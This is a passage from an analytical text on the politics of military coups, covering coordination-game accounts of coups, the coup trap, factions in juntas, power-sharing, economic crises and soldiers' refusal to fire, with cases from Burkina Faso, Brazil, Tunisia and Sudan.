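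His estimate also depends on what other officers will do, and their estimates depend on what he will do. Each officer does best to join if he expects the rest to join, and to stay loyal if he expects them to stay loyal, since an attempt would then have no chance. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Naunihal Singh used it in *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain why coups succeed or fail, drawing on a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

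Most of the officers whom Singh interviewed in Ghana said they had picked the side they thought would win, because they had to look after themselves and their soldiers. They said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice, so Singh rejected the view that a coup is like an election among officers. Singh also rejected the view in Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* that a coup is much like a battle, which the better organised side wins. Singh argued that both sides want to rule the country rather than wreck it, so they avoid heavy fighting and the losers usually surrender or flee.

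Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they head for the broadcasting station. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and the claim need not be true when they announce it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* links this tactic to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, because a broadcast tells each officer the news and also that all the others have heard it. Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which he attributed to the generals' greater control over information. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the junta had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The junta doubted that its troops would obey and called off its attack on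 the parliament.

A successful coup works partly like a broadcast, but its effect lasts longer. Every officer has seen the army change sides and knows that his colleagues saw it too. Lehoucq describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in Latin America, in which people widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon and plotters exploit that expectation. The same atmosphere appears in cases where his models predicted a coup that never happened, so it makes a coup possible but not certain.

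### Objections to the coordination account

Singh's evidence is narrower than his theory. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) points out in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely are from Ghana and that the dataset starts in 1950.

Orbach also disputes Singh's claim that ideology does not matter. During the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, many officers wavered while his fate was uncertain, and supporters began to desert the plot after Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Orbach attributes this to a belief, shared by plotters and loyalists, that ordinary soldiers would never follow their generals against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, after which nobody of importance could support it.

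These cases are a reason to amend Singh's account more than to reject it. Ideology mattered because it let each officer predict what the others would do. The cases also differ greatly from the situation of a typical coup ruler, who has held power for a few months and cannot rely on such devotion. Orbach's example from Turkey in 2016 is more relevant. The rebels seized a major television station and announced that they had won, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was free and addressed the country through a mobile phone. Crowds then surrounded the tanks. When both sides can reach the public, controlling a transmitter no longer determines what officers believe.

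A more awkward case is a 1967 counter-coup attempt in Ghana. Its target was the National Liberation Council, a junta that had seized power the year before. Singh says the attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* replies that, by Singh's own account, middle-ranking officers loyal to the junta arrested the plotters. Some officers fight for a ruler even when his chances look poor, and a few of them in the right place can be enough to stop a coup. The officer in the example would act this way if loyalty were worth 8 to him instead of 2, since he would then join a coup only if he thought its chance of success was above 89 percent.

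Payoffs may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Punishing failed plotters harshly should deter coups, yet Gassebner and colleagues found that states that repress their citizens had more of them. Rulers who fear coups may repress more, however, so this result does not show that punishment fails to deter.

### Rulers who overthrew a whole regime

The advantage that Sudduth and Bell found for rulers who replaced a whole regime seems to contradict the coup trap.

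Their explanation also rests on what rivals believe. In a dictatorship nobody can easily tell how much support the ruler has, because elections are absent or rigged, people pretend to be loyal, and weak rulers hold the same parades as strong ones. But a ruler who has just defeated a government and its defenders has shown his strength in a way that is hard to fake.

Such proof does not deter a foreign army, which need not care how strong the ruler's supporters are, or an assassin, who can avoid them. It also becomes outdated, because rulers change their allies. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan in a coup with Islamist backing, then broke with the movement and jailed its leading thinker, Hassan al-Turabi. In Sudduth and Bell's main model, the protection against outsiders was no longer statistically clear after eight or nine years in office.

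Sudduth and Bell then tested the coup trap directly, using data on 3,613 leader-years. The table shows their coefficients converted into yearly odds of removal, relative to autocrats who took power without a coup. A value of 2 means twice the odds, and the brackets give 95 percent intervals.

| How the ruler entered | Odds of removal by a regime-changing coup | Odds of removal by a reshuffling coup |
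|---|---|---|
| Regime-changing coup | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.81) | 1.10 (0.49 to 2.5) |
| Reshuffling coup | 1.20 (0.37 to 4.0) | 2.21 (1.09 to 4.5) |

Only two of the four results differ clearly from the usual odds. Rulers who took power in a regime-changing coup had about a sixth of the usual odds of losing it in another. Rulers who took power in a reshuffling coup had about twice the usual odds of losing it in another, but the increase became clear only after their first two years. Sudduth and Bell conclude that the coup trap consists of successive reshuffling coups.

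The intervals are wide because few rulers fell in each way. It is also hard to tell whether showing strength protects these rulers or simply having it does. An officer with the whole army behind him can scrap the constitution on his first day, while a weaker one may leave the old institutions in place. Rivals would then be right not to challenge the stronger officer, even if they had learned nothing from his victory.

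### Whether the two findings conflict

These findings conflict less than the headline figures suggest, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Londregan and Poole asked whether a country's government, elected or not, is more likely to fall if the country has had a coup. Sudduth and Bell compared autocrats with one another, and some of those autocrats were in serious trouble from the start, such as those a regime appointed during a crisis. A coup ruler can be safer than those autocrats but less safe than the head of a country that has never had a coup.

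A rough estimate of the combined risk assumes that rulers who entered without a coup face the two kinds of coup in the same proportion as the whole dataset, 83 reshuffles to 66 regime-changing coups. Compared with them, rulers who overthrew a regime have about 0.7 times the odds of falling to a coup of either kind, and rulers who entered by a reshuffle have about 1.8 times the odds. The average for all 203 coup-installed rulers in the data is about 1.2 times. So a coup raises the risk of another among autocrats too, but only modestly on average, and the increase falls on rulers who displaced a colleague.

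The calculation probably understates the harm that a coup does to the ruler it installs, because Sudduth and Bell's models, like Zhu's, control for military rule, and that hides some of the harm. Military dictatorship roughly doubles the odds of a reshuffling coup, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

The two explanations are also compatible. Officers learn from a successful coup that their army will abandon a ruler, which raises their estimate of *p* for any future attempt. If the coup replaces the whole regime, they also learn that the new ruler has strong backing, which lowers their estimate of *p* for anyone outside the group that backs him. This does little to deter his own supporters, who hold key positions and know one another. After a reshuffle, officers learn only that the army will abandon a ruler. On this reading, the greatest threat to a new junta comes from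 its own members.

### Burkina Faso in 2022

Burkina Faso had two coups in one year, after the period covered by Sudduth and Bell's data. President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré had won a second term in 2020, but his army was losing to jihadist insurgents. In November 2021 the insurgents killed about 50 gendarmes at Inata, a northern post that had run short of food. Soldiers mutinied on 23 January 2022 to demand better support. The next day, officers announced on state television that a junta, the Patriotic Movement for Safeguard and Restoration, had removed Kaboré, suspended the constitution and dissolved parliament. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba led the junta. Under Sudduth and Bell's definitions this was a regime-changing coup, and it should have protected Damiba from outsiders.

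Damiba had promised security but could not provide it. On 26 September an ambush near Gaskindé, on the road to the besieged town of Djibo, killed at least 11 soldiers escorting a supply convoy. Gunfire broke out in the capital, Ouagadougou, before dawn on 30 September. That evening soldiers announced on state television that Captain Ibrahim Traoré, a 34-year-old artillery officer and a member of Damiba's own movement, had replaced him.

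On 1 October Damiba declared that he had not given up. The general staff described the events as an internal crisis and did not openly take a side, so for a day or so each officer had to guess what the others would do. A rumour spread that Damiba was sheltering at a French base and planning a counter-attack, which France denied. Crowds came out in support of Traoré, and some of them attacked the French embassy. On 2 October, after religious and community leaders mediated, Damiba agreed to resign in return for guarantees, including his own safety, and left for Togo.

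The sequence fits the coordination account well, except for the crowds' role, since Singh argues that civilians have little influence over coups. Eight months earlier, officers had seen a president fall within two days. Loyalty to Damiba had also become less attractive, because it meant serving at poorly supplied posts under a commander who was losing the war. If loyalty is worth 0 instead of 2 in the example, the threshold falls from 56 to 44 percent. Singh's finding about rank explains less here, because a captain beat a lieutenant colonel.

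Damiba's fall also fits the distinction between outsiders and insiders, because the men who removed him came from his own junta and kept its name. In Mali, the leader of the coup that had brought Bah Ndaw to office later removed him too. These are the only two successful counter-coups since 2020, so they are weak evidence.

Traoré appears to have taken power in a reshuffling coup, although he suspended the constitution again and a coder could argue that he began a new regime. If it was a reshuffle, he falls in the higher-risk group in Sudduth and Bell's estimates, where the danger from a leader's own side is clearest after the second year. In September 2023, just before the end of his first year, his government announced that it had foiled a coup attempt by officers.

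## Splits among the officers and the return to barracks

The officers who removed Damiba kept power for themselves. In other juntas, similar quarrels have ended with the whole army handing the government back to civilians. Officers can accept this because most have a career to return to, and many care more about keeping the army united than about who runs the country.

### The game between two factions

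*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) draws on studies of officers in many societies. Officers differ so much in class, ethnic background and ideology that their profession does not predict their policies. But most professional soldiers value the survival and effectiveness of the military above everything else. They want discipline, promotions free of political interference, and enough money for good recruits and modern weapons. The worst outcome for them is a civil war in which one part of the army fights another.

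Geddes modeled these preferences as a game between a majority faction that would rather stay in the barracks and a minority faction that would rather govern. She made up the payoffs to rank the outcomes. Each cell gives the majority's payoff first.

| | Minority moves to govern | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority moves to govern** | 4, 5 (a united army rules) | 0, −10 (the coup succeeds against the minority's opposition) |
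| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 (the minority's coup fails) | 5, 4 (a united army stays out) |

A minority of officers does worst when it attempts a coup alone, because its members may face dismissal, court martial or execution. The majority also loses, since a frightened government will interfere more in the army's affairs. If the majority takes power against the minority's wishes, it purges its opponents, which weakens the army and gives the purged officers reason to plot.

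Once the army is united, in government or in the barracks, neither faction gains by acting alone. Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who disagree about whether to see a film or an opera but would rather go together than apart. The officer in the earlier example, who was deciding whether to join a plot, cared only about which side would win and what it would do to him. Here the factions also disagree about which side should win, but each would rather lose the argument than split the army.

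The payoffs also determine how confident each faction must be before it moves. If *q* is the chance that the minority will join, the majority does better by seizing power when:

- 4*q* > 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*)
- which simplifies to *q* > 5/6, or about 83 percent

The same calculation for the minority gives 62 percent. Geddes treats the logic as unchanged once the army governs, so the calculation also applies to leaving office. The majority will leave if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that the minority will too, and the minority will leave if it thinks there is more than a 38 percent chance that the majority will. With these numbers, a withdrawal is easier to start than a coup. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented payoffs, but the direction of the result follows from how badly a faction fares when it acts without the rest of the army.

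The faction that moves first gets its way if the other officers believe it will. In Spain in February 1981, plotters seized the parliament and expected the other officers and King Juan Carlos to accept it. Many officers sympathised because they feared the government would concede too much to Basque and Catalan nationalists. But the king telephoned the regional commanders and told them he would resist. Some obeyed him out of loyalty, and others because they took his call as a sign that their colleagues would obey. One of the plotters later said that the king's phone line should be cut next time.

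### From a quarrel to a negotiated exit

Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, describes how officers in the game come to leave government. Leading officers split over how to handle economic trouble or which of them will be the next president. Each side seeks support among the commanders, and officers with no strong view on the dispute begin to worry that units will fight one another. Some who were content to govern now prefer to return to the barracks. One faction can then move first to bring this about. A military president is especially well placed to do so, and most officers will follow him. Hardliners can instead try to oust a moderate president, though at greater risk. In some countries, officers who wanted to leave government had to remove the faction in power first, usually in a bloodless coup.

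Outgoing officers then negotiate with civilians, and have bargained for amnesties, limits on which parties may compete, and electoral rules that disadvantage the left. They have little to lose from a handover, because all but the most senior can resume their careers, and nervous new governments have often raised military pay and budgets. Geddes observes that military governments rarely break these agreements, because they make them when most officers already want to leave. Personalist rulers, by contrast, make promises under pressure and break them as soon as they can.

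Factions in other regimes do not have this option. Members of a ruling party want office for its own sake, so both sides in a quarrel do best by staying in power together, and most members keep quiet until one side wins. Members of a strongman's circle may lose their income, or their lives, if he falls. Quarrels occur in all these regimes, but only in military ones is leaving office an acceptable way to settle them.

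The argument depends on officers valuing the army as an institution. At times in some countries, including Bolivia, Nigeria and Thailand, soldiers joined the army partly to get rich. Geddes concedes that where greed outweighs concern for the institution, officers are less likely to stand up to an ambitious leader. Such officers also have more to lose by leaving office.

### Brazil's eleven-year withdrawal

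Brazil's armed forces took power in a coup in 1964 and gave it up in 1985. Senior officers, consulting a few civilians, chose each president, so every succession could divide them. General Ernesto Geisel became president in March 1974 and promised a slow and controlled relaxation of the dictatorship. Officers in the security services resisted. After two prisoners died within three months at an army interrogation centre in São Paulo, Geisel dismissed the general who commanded the region in January 1976.

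The larger confrontation came on 12 October 1977, when Geisel dismissed the army minister, General Sylvio Frota, who wanted to be the next president and had the hardliners' support. Frota called the army's senior commanders to Brasília, but they went to Geisel instead. In the terms of the game, the president moved first and the other officers believed him, so nobody had to fight.

Geisel then let the decree that allowed presidents to close Congress and suspend political rights expire at the end of 1978. In March 1979 he handed power to General João Figueiredo, his chosen successor. That August, Congress passed an amnesty for political crimes and "connected" ones, which in practice protected torturers as well as the regime's opponents. The opposition won the largest states in the elections for governor in November 1982.

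In April 1984, after huge rallies for a direct presidential election, Brazil's Congress narrowly rejected one. That left the choice to an electoral college whose rules the regime had written. But the government's party split over its candidate, and the dissidents joined the opposition's Tancredo Neves, who had assured the generals that he would not seek revenge. He won in January 1985 by 480 votes to 180. He fell ill before his inauguration, and his running mate José Sarney, until recently the head of the government's party, took office on 15 March.

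Officers controlled the pace of this withdrawal but not all of it, since a debt crisis and the rallies made staying in power harder. A regime can also last long after its leaders decide to leave, as this one did for 11 of its 21 years after Geisel had announced his intention.

### How military regimes end

Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report in *Military Rule* that leaders lose office more often in military regimes than in any other kind of autocracy, and that other officers carry out most of the removals. Most of these coups change the leader but leave the regime in place. The regimes themselves usually end without force.

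| Type of regime | Force ended it | Democracy followed | Members of the old regime ran in the transitional election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 43% | 62% | 19% |
| Dominant-party | 64% | under 45% | 83% |
| Personalist | over 90% | 36% | 78% |

The first two columns of figures cover regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2010. The share of personalist regimes ended by force is higher than the 80 percent given earlier, but the ranking is the same. Nearly all the military regimes that ended peacefully gave way to democracy.

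Geddes estimated that military regimes were more than three times as likely to break down as personalist ones, even after controlling for income, growth and region. These controls matter because many military regimes were in South America, which was richer than most regions with personalist regimes.

The classification of regimes is a more serious problem. The researchers count a general who sidelines his colleagues and refuses to leave as personalist, which makes military regimes look more willing to negotiate. Current or former officers ruled in 54 percent of the country-years that the dataset codes as personalist. The 43 percent in the table therefore applies only to juntas that were still collective when they fell. The chance of a peaceful exit is lower for officers who have just seized power, because one of them may yet escape the others' control.

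Officers who are giving up power usually supervise an election among civilians. The coup leaders in Chad, Guinea and Gabon instead ran for office themselves and won, and an election of this kind may keep a general in power.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Plotters often foresee that one of them may take over, and they try to prevent it. Before Argentina's 1976 coup, factions in the armed forces spent months negotiating how to share power, and the cumbersome institutions they designed at times almost paralysed the government. Officers in Chile and Brazil relied on their judgement of one man's character. Chile's junta chose Augusto Pinochet as its head partly for his seniority and partly because he seemed a wooden professional who respected rules, but he went on to dominate the regime. Brazilian officers had chosen Humberto Castello Branco in 1964 for similar reasons, and he kept to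 the bargain.

Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that in a dictatorship no independent authority can guarantee that the ruler will share power as agreed. A court that could overrule him would itself hold the ruling power. In Svolik's model, from *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the ruler can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. He cannot credibly promise to hold back, because once he is strong enough to ignore the threat he has no reason to keep his word.

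His allies also can't see his moves clearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler tries to grab power in 20 of every 100 years. He makes a suspicious appointment, such as putting a relative in charge of the palace guard, in 90 percent of those years and in 30 percent of the others. His allies will see 42 suspicious appointments, of which 18 are part of a power grab and 24 are innocent. If they strike every time, most of their coups will be against a ruler who has kept the bargain, but if they wait for proof, he will get most of what he wants.

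Waiting also weakens the allies' threat of a coup. In the earlier example, an officer joined a plot only if he put its chance of success above 56 percent. If the allies start with a 65 percent chance and each power grab they let pass lowers it by ten points, a single grab reduces it to 55 percent, too low for him to join. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and established once the ruler has gathered so much power that they cannot.

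Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because people inside a regime usually notice when the ruler dismisses or arrests a rival. They may still do nothing, because every member of the elite would benefit if someone stopped the ruler, but only the plotters would be punished if the attempt failed. Each therefore has reason to wait for someone else to act.

Geddes and colleagues note that a ruler can make his promises more believable by retiring from active duty, which gives up control over other officers' careers, and by letting fellow officers run the ministries and security services. Pinochet, by contrast, stayed on active duty and controlled army promotions for 16 years. The other generals must promise in return not to overthrow the ruler, but they can keep that promise only if their subordinates obey them. In an army divided by ethnic or personal rivalries, a bargain with the generals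 does not protect the ruler from their colonels. He then has reason to build up a civilian party as a counterweight, which makes him less dependent on the officers who were meant to restrain him.

Insiders are a serious danger to rulers in every kind of autocracy. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik describes the two basic problems of dictatorship as sharing power with allies and controlling the population. In his data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed more than two thirds of those who lost power by unconstitutional means. Like the Archigos figure, this share leaves out regular exits.

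### What happens to ousted rulers

A ruler's willingness to leave depends partly on what he expects afterwards. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist leaders went into exile or prison, or were killed, immediately after losing office, compared with 37 percent of dominant-party leaders. Military rulers and monarchs fell in between. In most kinds of regime, leaders fared worse if the regime fell with them, because enemies rather than former allies then decided their fate. This was not true of military rulers, perhaps because an officer who overthrows a colleague fears the colleague's remaining friends in the army and so treats him no more gently than an outsider would.

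The government that follows also matters. The table gives the share of leaders who escaped all three punishments when their regimes collapsed.

| Type of regime | Escaped punishment if a new dictatorship followed | Escaped punishment if democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Every kind of ruler does better under a democracy, so it may seem odd that strongmen resist negotiating one. The reason is that a ruler who holds on may not fall at all. Suppose that he cares only about avoiding punishment, and that if he refuses to negotiate he either survives or loses power to a new dictatorship. He should then hold on as long as:

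- chance of being overthrown < risk of punishment under democracy ÷ risk of punishment under a new dictatorship

A personalist ruler should refuse to leave unless he thinks his chance of being overthrown is above 76 percent (0.64/0.84). The threshold is 59 percent for the head of a military regime and 31 percent for a party leader.

These figures are rough because they treat exile as equal to death and ignore the pleasures of office. Rulers who negotiated may also have made fewer enemies, which would exaggerate the benefit of negotiating. Fear alone cannot explain how long regimes last, since by this calculation party leaders should give up power most readily, yet their regimes outlast both of the other types. Fear better explains why strongmen so rarely negotiate an exit once they are in trouble.

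Former strongmen get less protection in a democracy because they have usually weakened the institutions that could protect them. A professional army or a strong party can survive a change of regime and hold the new government to a promise of immunity. A ruler who has weakened both has nobody to enforce that promise. His allies faced the same problem with the promises he made to them.

The leader also has more to fear from giving up power than the officers below him do. In a military regime, those officers can overrule him, or replace him with someone who will negotiate, and then go back to their posts. Once he has escaped their control, he decides whether the regime gives up power.

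Amnesties may not last, either. Geddes found that, as of 1998, no democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for crimes committed under a dictatorship, with or without an amnesty. She concluded that these guarantees had mattered less than they seemed to at the time. Argentina's Supreme Court struck down the country's amnesty laws in 2005, and courts have since convicted hundreds of people. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld its amnesty in 2010. A junta offered immunity now must weigh both precedents, and the Argentine one is a reason to stay in power.

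## Economic crisis, mass protest and soldiers who refuse to fire

An economic slump can bring down a ruler even if his officers don't want to give up political power. He may run short of money to pay his enforcers and allies, or protests may break out that the enforcers have to confront. Both happened to Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, who took power in a coup in 1989 and lost it in April 2019.

### From a slump to the loss of power

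A ruler who seized office illegally has few claims on other people's loyalty, so he pays for much of it with salaries, contracts and posts. When a recession reduces his tax revenue, he can cut what he pays, or print money and let inflation reduce its value. Officers who earn less from his survival have less reason to turn plotters away.

Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, gives further reasons why a weak economy hurts leaders. People with a say in who rules may treat growth as a sign of the leader's competence, even when its causes lie abroad. Unemployment also rises, which makes it easier for an opposition to recruit. But Burke notes that an anxious public may prefer an experienced ruler in a crisis, and that fast growth can strain a society by widening inequality.

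An economic slump usually leads to protest that threatens the ruler only after several steps. *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (Krishnarajan 2018) describes four. People become unhappy with the economy, and then they blame the regime. Citizens or members of the elite challenge it through protest, rebellion or a coup, and the regime falls if it cannot resist. A ruler can interrupt this sequence at any point. According to Bueno de Mesquita and a co-author, leaders who fear revolution can spend more on public goods to buy off potential rebels, or they can restrict the public goods that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly.

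Both responses are easier for a ruler whose income does not depend on taxpayers. In a study of autocracies since 1875, Krishnarajan found that leaders with large revenues from natural resources were less vulnerable to economic crises. These revenues were steady, paid for repression and made it easier to borrow abroad. The protection is presumably weaker when the crisis begins with a fall in the resource's price.

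### How much growth reduces the risk

Zhu's claim about how much economic growth protects leaders cannot be right. In the model that updates each leader's circumstances every year, the hazard ratio for growth is 0.13, which Zhu interprets as 87 percent less risk of removal for every extra percentage point of growth. A ten-point slump would then multiply a leader's risk by more than 700 million.

The mistake is in the units. Zhu defines the growth variable as this year's income per head divided by its average over the previous five years. A country whose income has not changed scores 1, and one that has grown steadily by 5 percent a year scores about 1.15. The ratio of 0.13 therefore applies to a whole unit, such as the difference between 1 and 2. For one hundredth of a unit, the equivalent of one percentage point, the hazard ratio is:

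- 0.13^0.01 = 0.98

This means about 2 percent less risk for each point the ratio rises, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.5 to 3.5 percent. The standard error supports this interpretation, since it would be about a hundred times too large if the variable were measured in percentage points. A ten-point fall in the ratio would raise a leader's risk by about 23 percent, which for a coup-installed leader with the average hazard means an increase from 7.5 to about 9.2 percent a year.

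The income result has a similar problem. Zhu reads the hazard ratio of 0.96 as 4 percent less risk for each additional $10,000 of income per head, but an earlier chapter measures income in thousands of dollars. If the ratio applies to each $1,000, an additional $10,000 cuts the risk by about a third. The standard error again fits the smaller unit better.

Djuve and colleagues estimated how growth and income affect the chance that a regime, democratic or not, breaks down in the following year. The table converts their coefficients into changes in the yearly odds, assuming they measured growth in percentage points, as the size of the coefficients suggests.

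| Type of breakdown | Effect of growth ten points lower | Effect of doubling income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Any, 1946–2013, regimes as Geddes and colleagues define them | +58% | −20% |
| Any, 1946–2013, regimes as Djuve and colleagues define them | +52% | −16% |
| Any, 1789–2014 | +16% | −12% |
| Coup, 1789–2014 | +9% | −14% (could be chance) |
| Popular uprising, 1789–2014 | +16% | −37% |
| Reform guided by the rulers, 1789–2014 | −10% (could be chance) | −1% (could be chance) |

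The effect of growth is much smaller over the longer period, perhaps partly because nineteenth-century income estimates are less reliable, and errors in them tend to make the effect look smaller. If the post-war estimate in the first row held for military regimes, one with a 13 percent chance of falling in a normal year would have a 19 percent chance after a ten-point slump. Poverty is strongly linked to uprisings but has no clear link to coups that end regimes.

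A correlation between slumps and removals does not show which causes which, since investors may leave a country because they expect its government to fall. Burke addressed this with data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, using only changes in growth that came from outside politics, through the world prices of a country's exports, growth in the countries that bought them, rainfall and temperature. Faster growth made leaders less likely to lose office, whether by regular means or by coup, and the effect was similar in democracies and autocracies. The method works only if these forces affect leaders through growth alone. This is doubtful for the weather, because a drought can cause hunger and fighting over land even if national income barely changes.

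Krishnarajan reports that recent worldwide studies are almost evenly divided on whether economic crises destabilise regimes, and attributes part of the disagreement to how they measure a crisis. Krishnarajan finds that long slumps and high inflation had stronger effects than ordinary swings in yearly growth, sudden shocks, or banking, currency or debt crises. Many studies used yearly growth and so would have missed much of the effect.

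Several rulers who took power by coup survived long recessions, including Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo (1975–83), Augusto Pinochet in Chile (1982–83) and Bashir (1992–93 and 2011–12). These cases do not show that recessions are harmless, because a 23 percent increase in a small yearly risk of losing power would still leave most rulers in office.

### Why dictatorships once looked immune to crisis

Przeworski and his co-authors found no effect of crises on dictatorships because their data left out every collapse that led to another dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues count these collapses as more than half of all autocratic breakdowns since the Second World War. The missing cases were mostly military and personalist regimes in poorer countries.

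Counting only new democracies is especially misleading in studies of economic slumps, because slumps tend to bring down regimes by force. Djuve and colleagues estimate that slow growth is associated with more coups and uprisings but not with more reform from above. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that fell without force. If a worldwide recession caused ten more dictatorships to fall by force, a researcher who counted only new democracies would probably record one or two of them.

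### Coups that cause slumps

A junta may inherit a slump or cause one. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, compared countries where coup attempts succeeded with countries where they failed. Both groups had enough political trouble to produce an attempt, and small accidents often decide whether it succeeds, so differences in later growth are more likely to come from the coup than from the problems that led to it.

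Meyersson found that in countries with more democratic institutions, a successful coup cut growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade, leaving the country about 10 to 12 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. In more autocratic countries, the effects were smaller and positive, but imprecisely estimated. An officer who overthrows an elected government therefore probably makes it harder for himself to stay in power.

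Slower growth alone probably does not make it much harder to stay in power. By Zhu's estimate, growth that stays 1.3 percentage points lower for several years raises a leader's yearly risk of removal by only about 8 percent of its previous level. Coups against elected governments also led to more debt, lower social spending and more frequent severe crises. These could matter more, because a severe crisis can bring out people who would not protest over a gradual loss of income.

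### The order to fire

When a crowd grows too large for the police to disperse, the ruler must either ask armed men to shoot at it or let it stay. He gives the order to commanders, who may pass it on, delay it or refuse. Soldiers who receive the order then decide whether to shoot at people, shoot into the air, stand aside or join the crowd. The ruler's survival can therefore depend on people with no say in policy. Automated policing could reduce that dependence.

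A soldier has reasons both to obey and to refuse. Suppose that refusing costs him *r* in punishment and lost pay if the ruler survives. Firing costs him *c* in guilt and shame whatever happens, and another *f* in revenge or prosecution if the ruler falls. If *p* is the chance that the ruler falls, the soldier refuses when:

- (1 − *p*) × *r* < *c* + *p* × *f*
- which simplifies to *p* > (*r* − *c*)/(*r* + *f*)

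The table uses invented values, with *f* at 10. It gives the chance of the ruler's fall above which the soldier refuses.

| | Crowd of strangers (*c* = 2) | Crowd that includes neighbours and relatives (*c* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| His pay keeps its value (*r* = 10) | 40% | 20% |
| Inflation has destroyed much of his pay (*r* = 7) | 29% | 6% |

In this example, a slump makes refusal more likely because it reduces what the soldier loses by refusing and brings people he does not want to shoot into the streets. A ruler can raise the threshold again by punishing refusal more harshly or by using troops from distant regions. Earlier killings can also help the ruler, because a soldier who already expects prosecution if the ruler falls adds little to his own danger by firing again. If *f* falls to zero, the 40 percent in the first cell rises to 80 percent.

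Each refusal also makes other units more likely to refuse. Suppose ten companies guard a capital. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second once it has seen one refusal, the third once it has seen two, and so on, so all ten refuse. If the second company needs to see two refusals, the cascade stops after the first company and the other nine fire. Two almost identical armies can therefore behave in opposite ways, and the ruler cannot know beforehand how his will behave.

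Generals face the same uncertainty. If some units fire and others protect the crowd, the army may end up fighting itself, which most professional officers fear above all. Generals can avoid this by removing the ruler before ordering troops to fire. Sudduth and Bell attributed 4 percent of exits to mass protest, but they may have counted some removals of this kind as coups, so protest probably matters more than that figure suggests.

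Outsiders seldom learn what orders the ruler gave. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who took power in a 1987 coup, fled on 14 January 2011 after weeks of protest in which the police had shot many demonstrators. The army deployed but did not fire on the crowds. Its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, is widely said to have refused an order to fire, but whether he ever received one is disputed. Geddes and colleagues record that military and civilian elites who had supported Ben Ali then cooperated in a move towards democracy.

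### How often uprisings succeed

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government of any kind, expel a foreign occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns fully succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Larger nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause defections in the security forces, and campaigns that caused defections were several times as likely to win.

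Part of the association between defections and successful uprisings probably arises because soldiers abandon a ruler when they think he is about to fall. Suppose 30 of 100 uprisings would have won whatever the soldiers did, and soldiers changed sides only in those 30, once the result was obvious. Every defection would then coincide with a victory without having caused it. Defections probably do have some effect, because a ruler whose troops will not act cannot clear the streets, but the effect is probably smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

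Nonviolent campaigns have become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 percent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent did after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to about 8 percent. Crowds also shrank, from an average peak of 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations rather than strikes and other non-cooperation, and that governments had learned to divide them and monitor them online.

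Some of the most recent campaigns had not finished when Chenoweth counted them, so the final success rate for the decade may be somewhat higher. The decline does not show that rulers were safer from protest, because their risk also depends on how often people rise against them. Chenoweth counted more new nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, and Djuve and colleagues found that in the years before 2016 the share of regimes ended by uprisings had risen almost to its earlier peaks.

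### Sudan in 2013 and 2019

Economic trouble started both the protests that Bashir survived in 2013 and the ones during which he lost power in 2019. His forces fired on the protesters in 2013, but in 2019 many of them stood aside or protected the crowds.

South Sudan became independent in July 2011 and took about three quarters of Sudan's oil production with it, so Bashir lost much of the income that had protected him. In September 2013 his government cut fuel subsidies, and protests broke out in Khartoum and other cities. Security forces shot into the crowds and killed more than 170 people, according to human rights groups. The protests faded within weeks.

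By late 2018 inflation was around 70 percent a year and the banks were running out of cash. On 19 December, after the price of bread tripled, people in the northern town of Atbara protested, and the protests spread across the country. Doctors, teachers and other professionals helped organise them. The security forces killed dozens of people over the following months, but the protests continued.

On 6 April 2019 a huge crowd camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum, forcing the soldiers to choose whether to protect the protesters. Over the next few nights, security service agents tried to clear the camp with gunfire, while some soldiers sheltered protesters and shot back. On 11 April the defence minister, Awad Ibn Auf, announced that the army had arrested Bashir. The crowd rejected Ibn Auf as well, and he handed power the next day to General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan.

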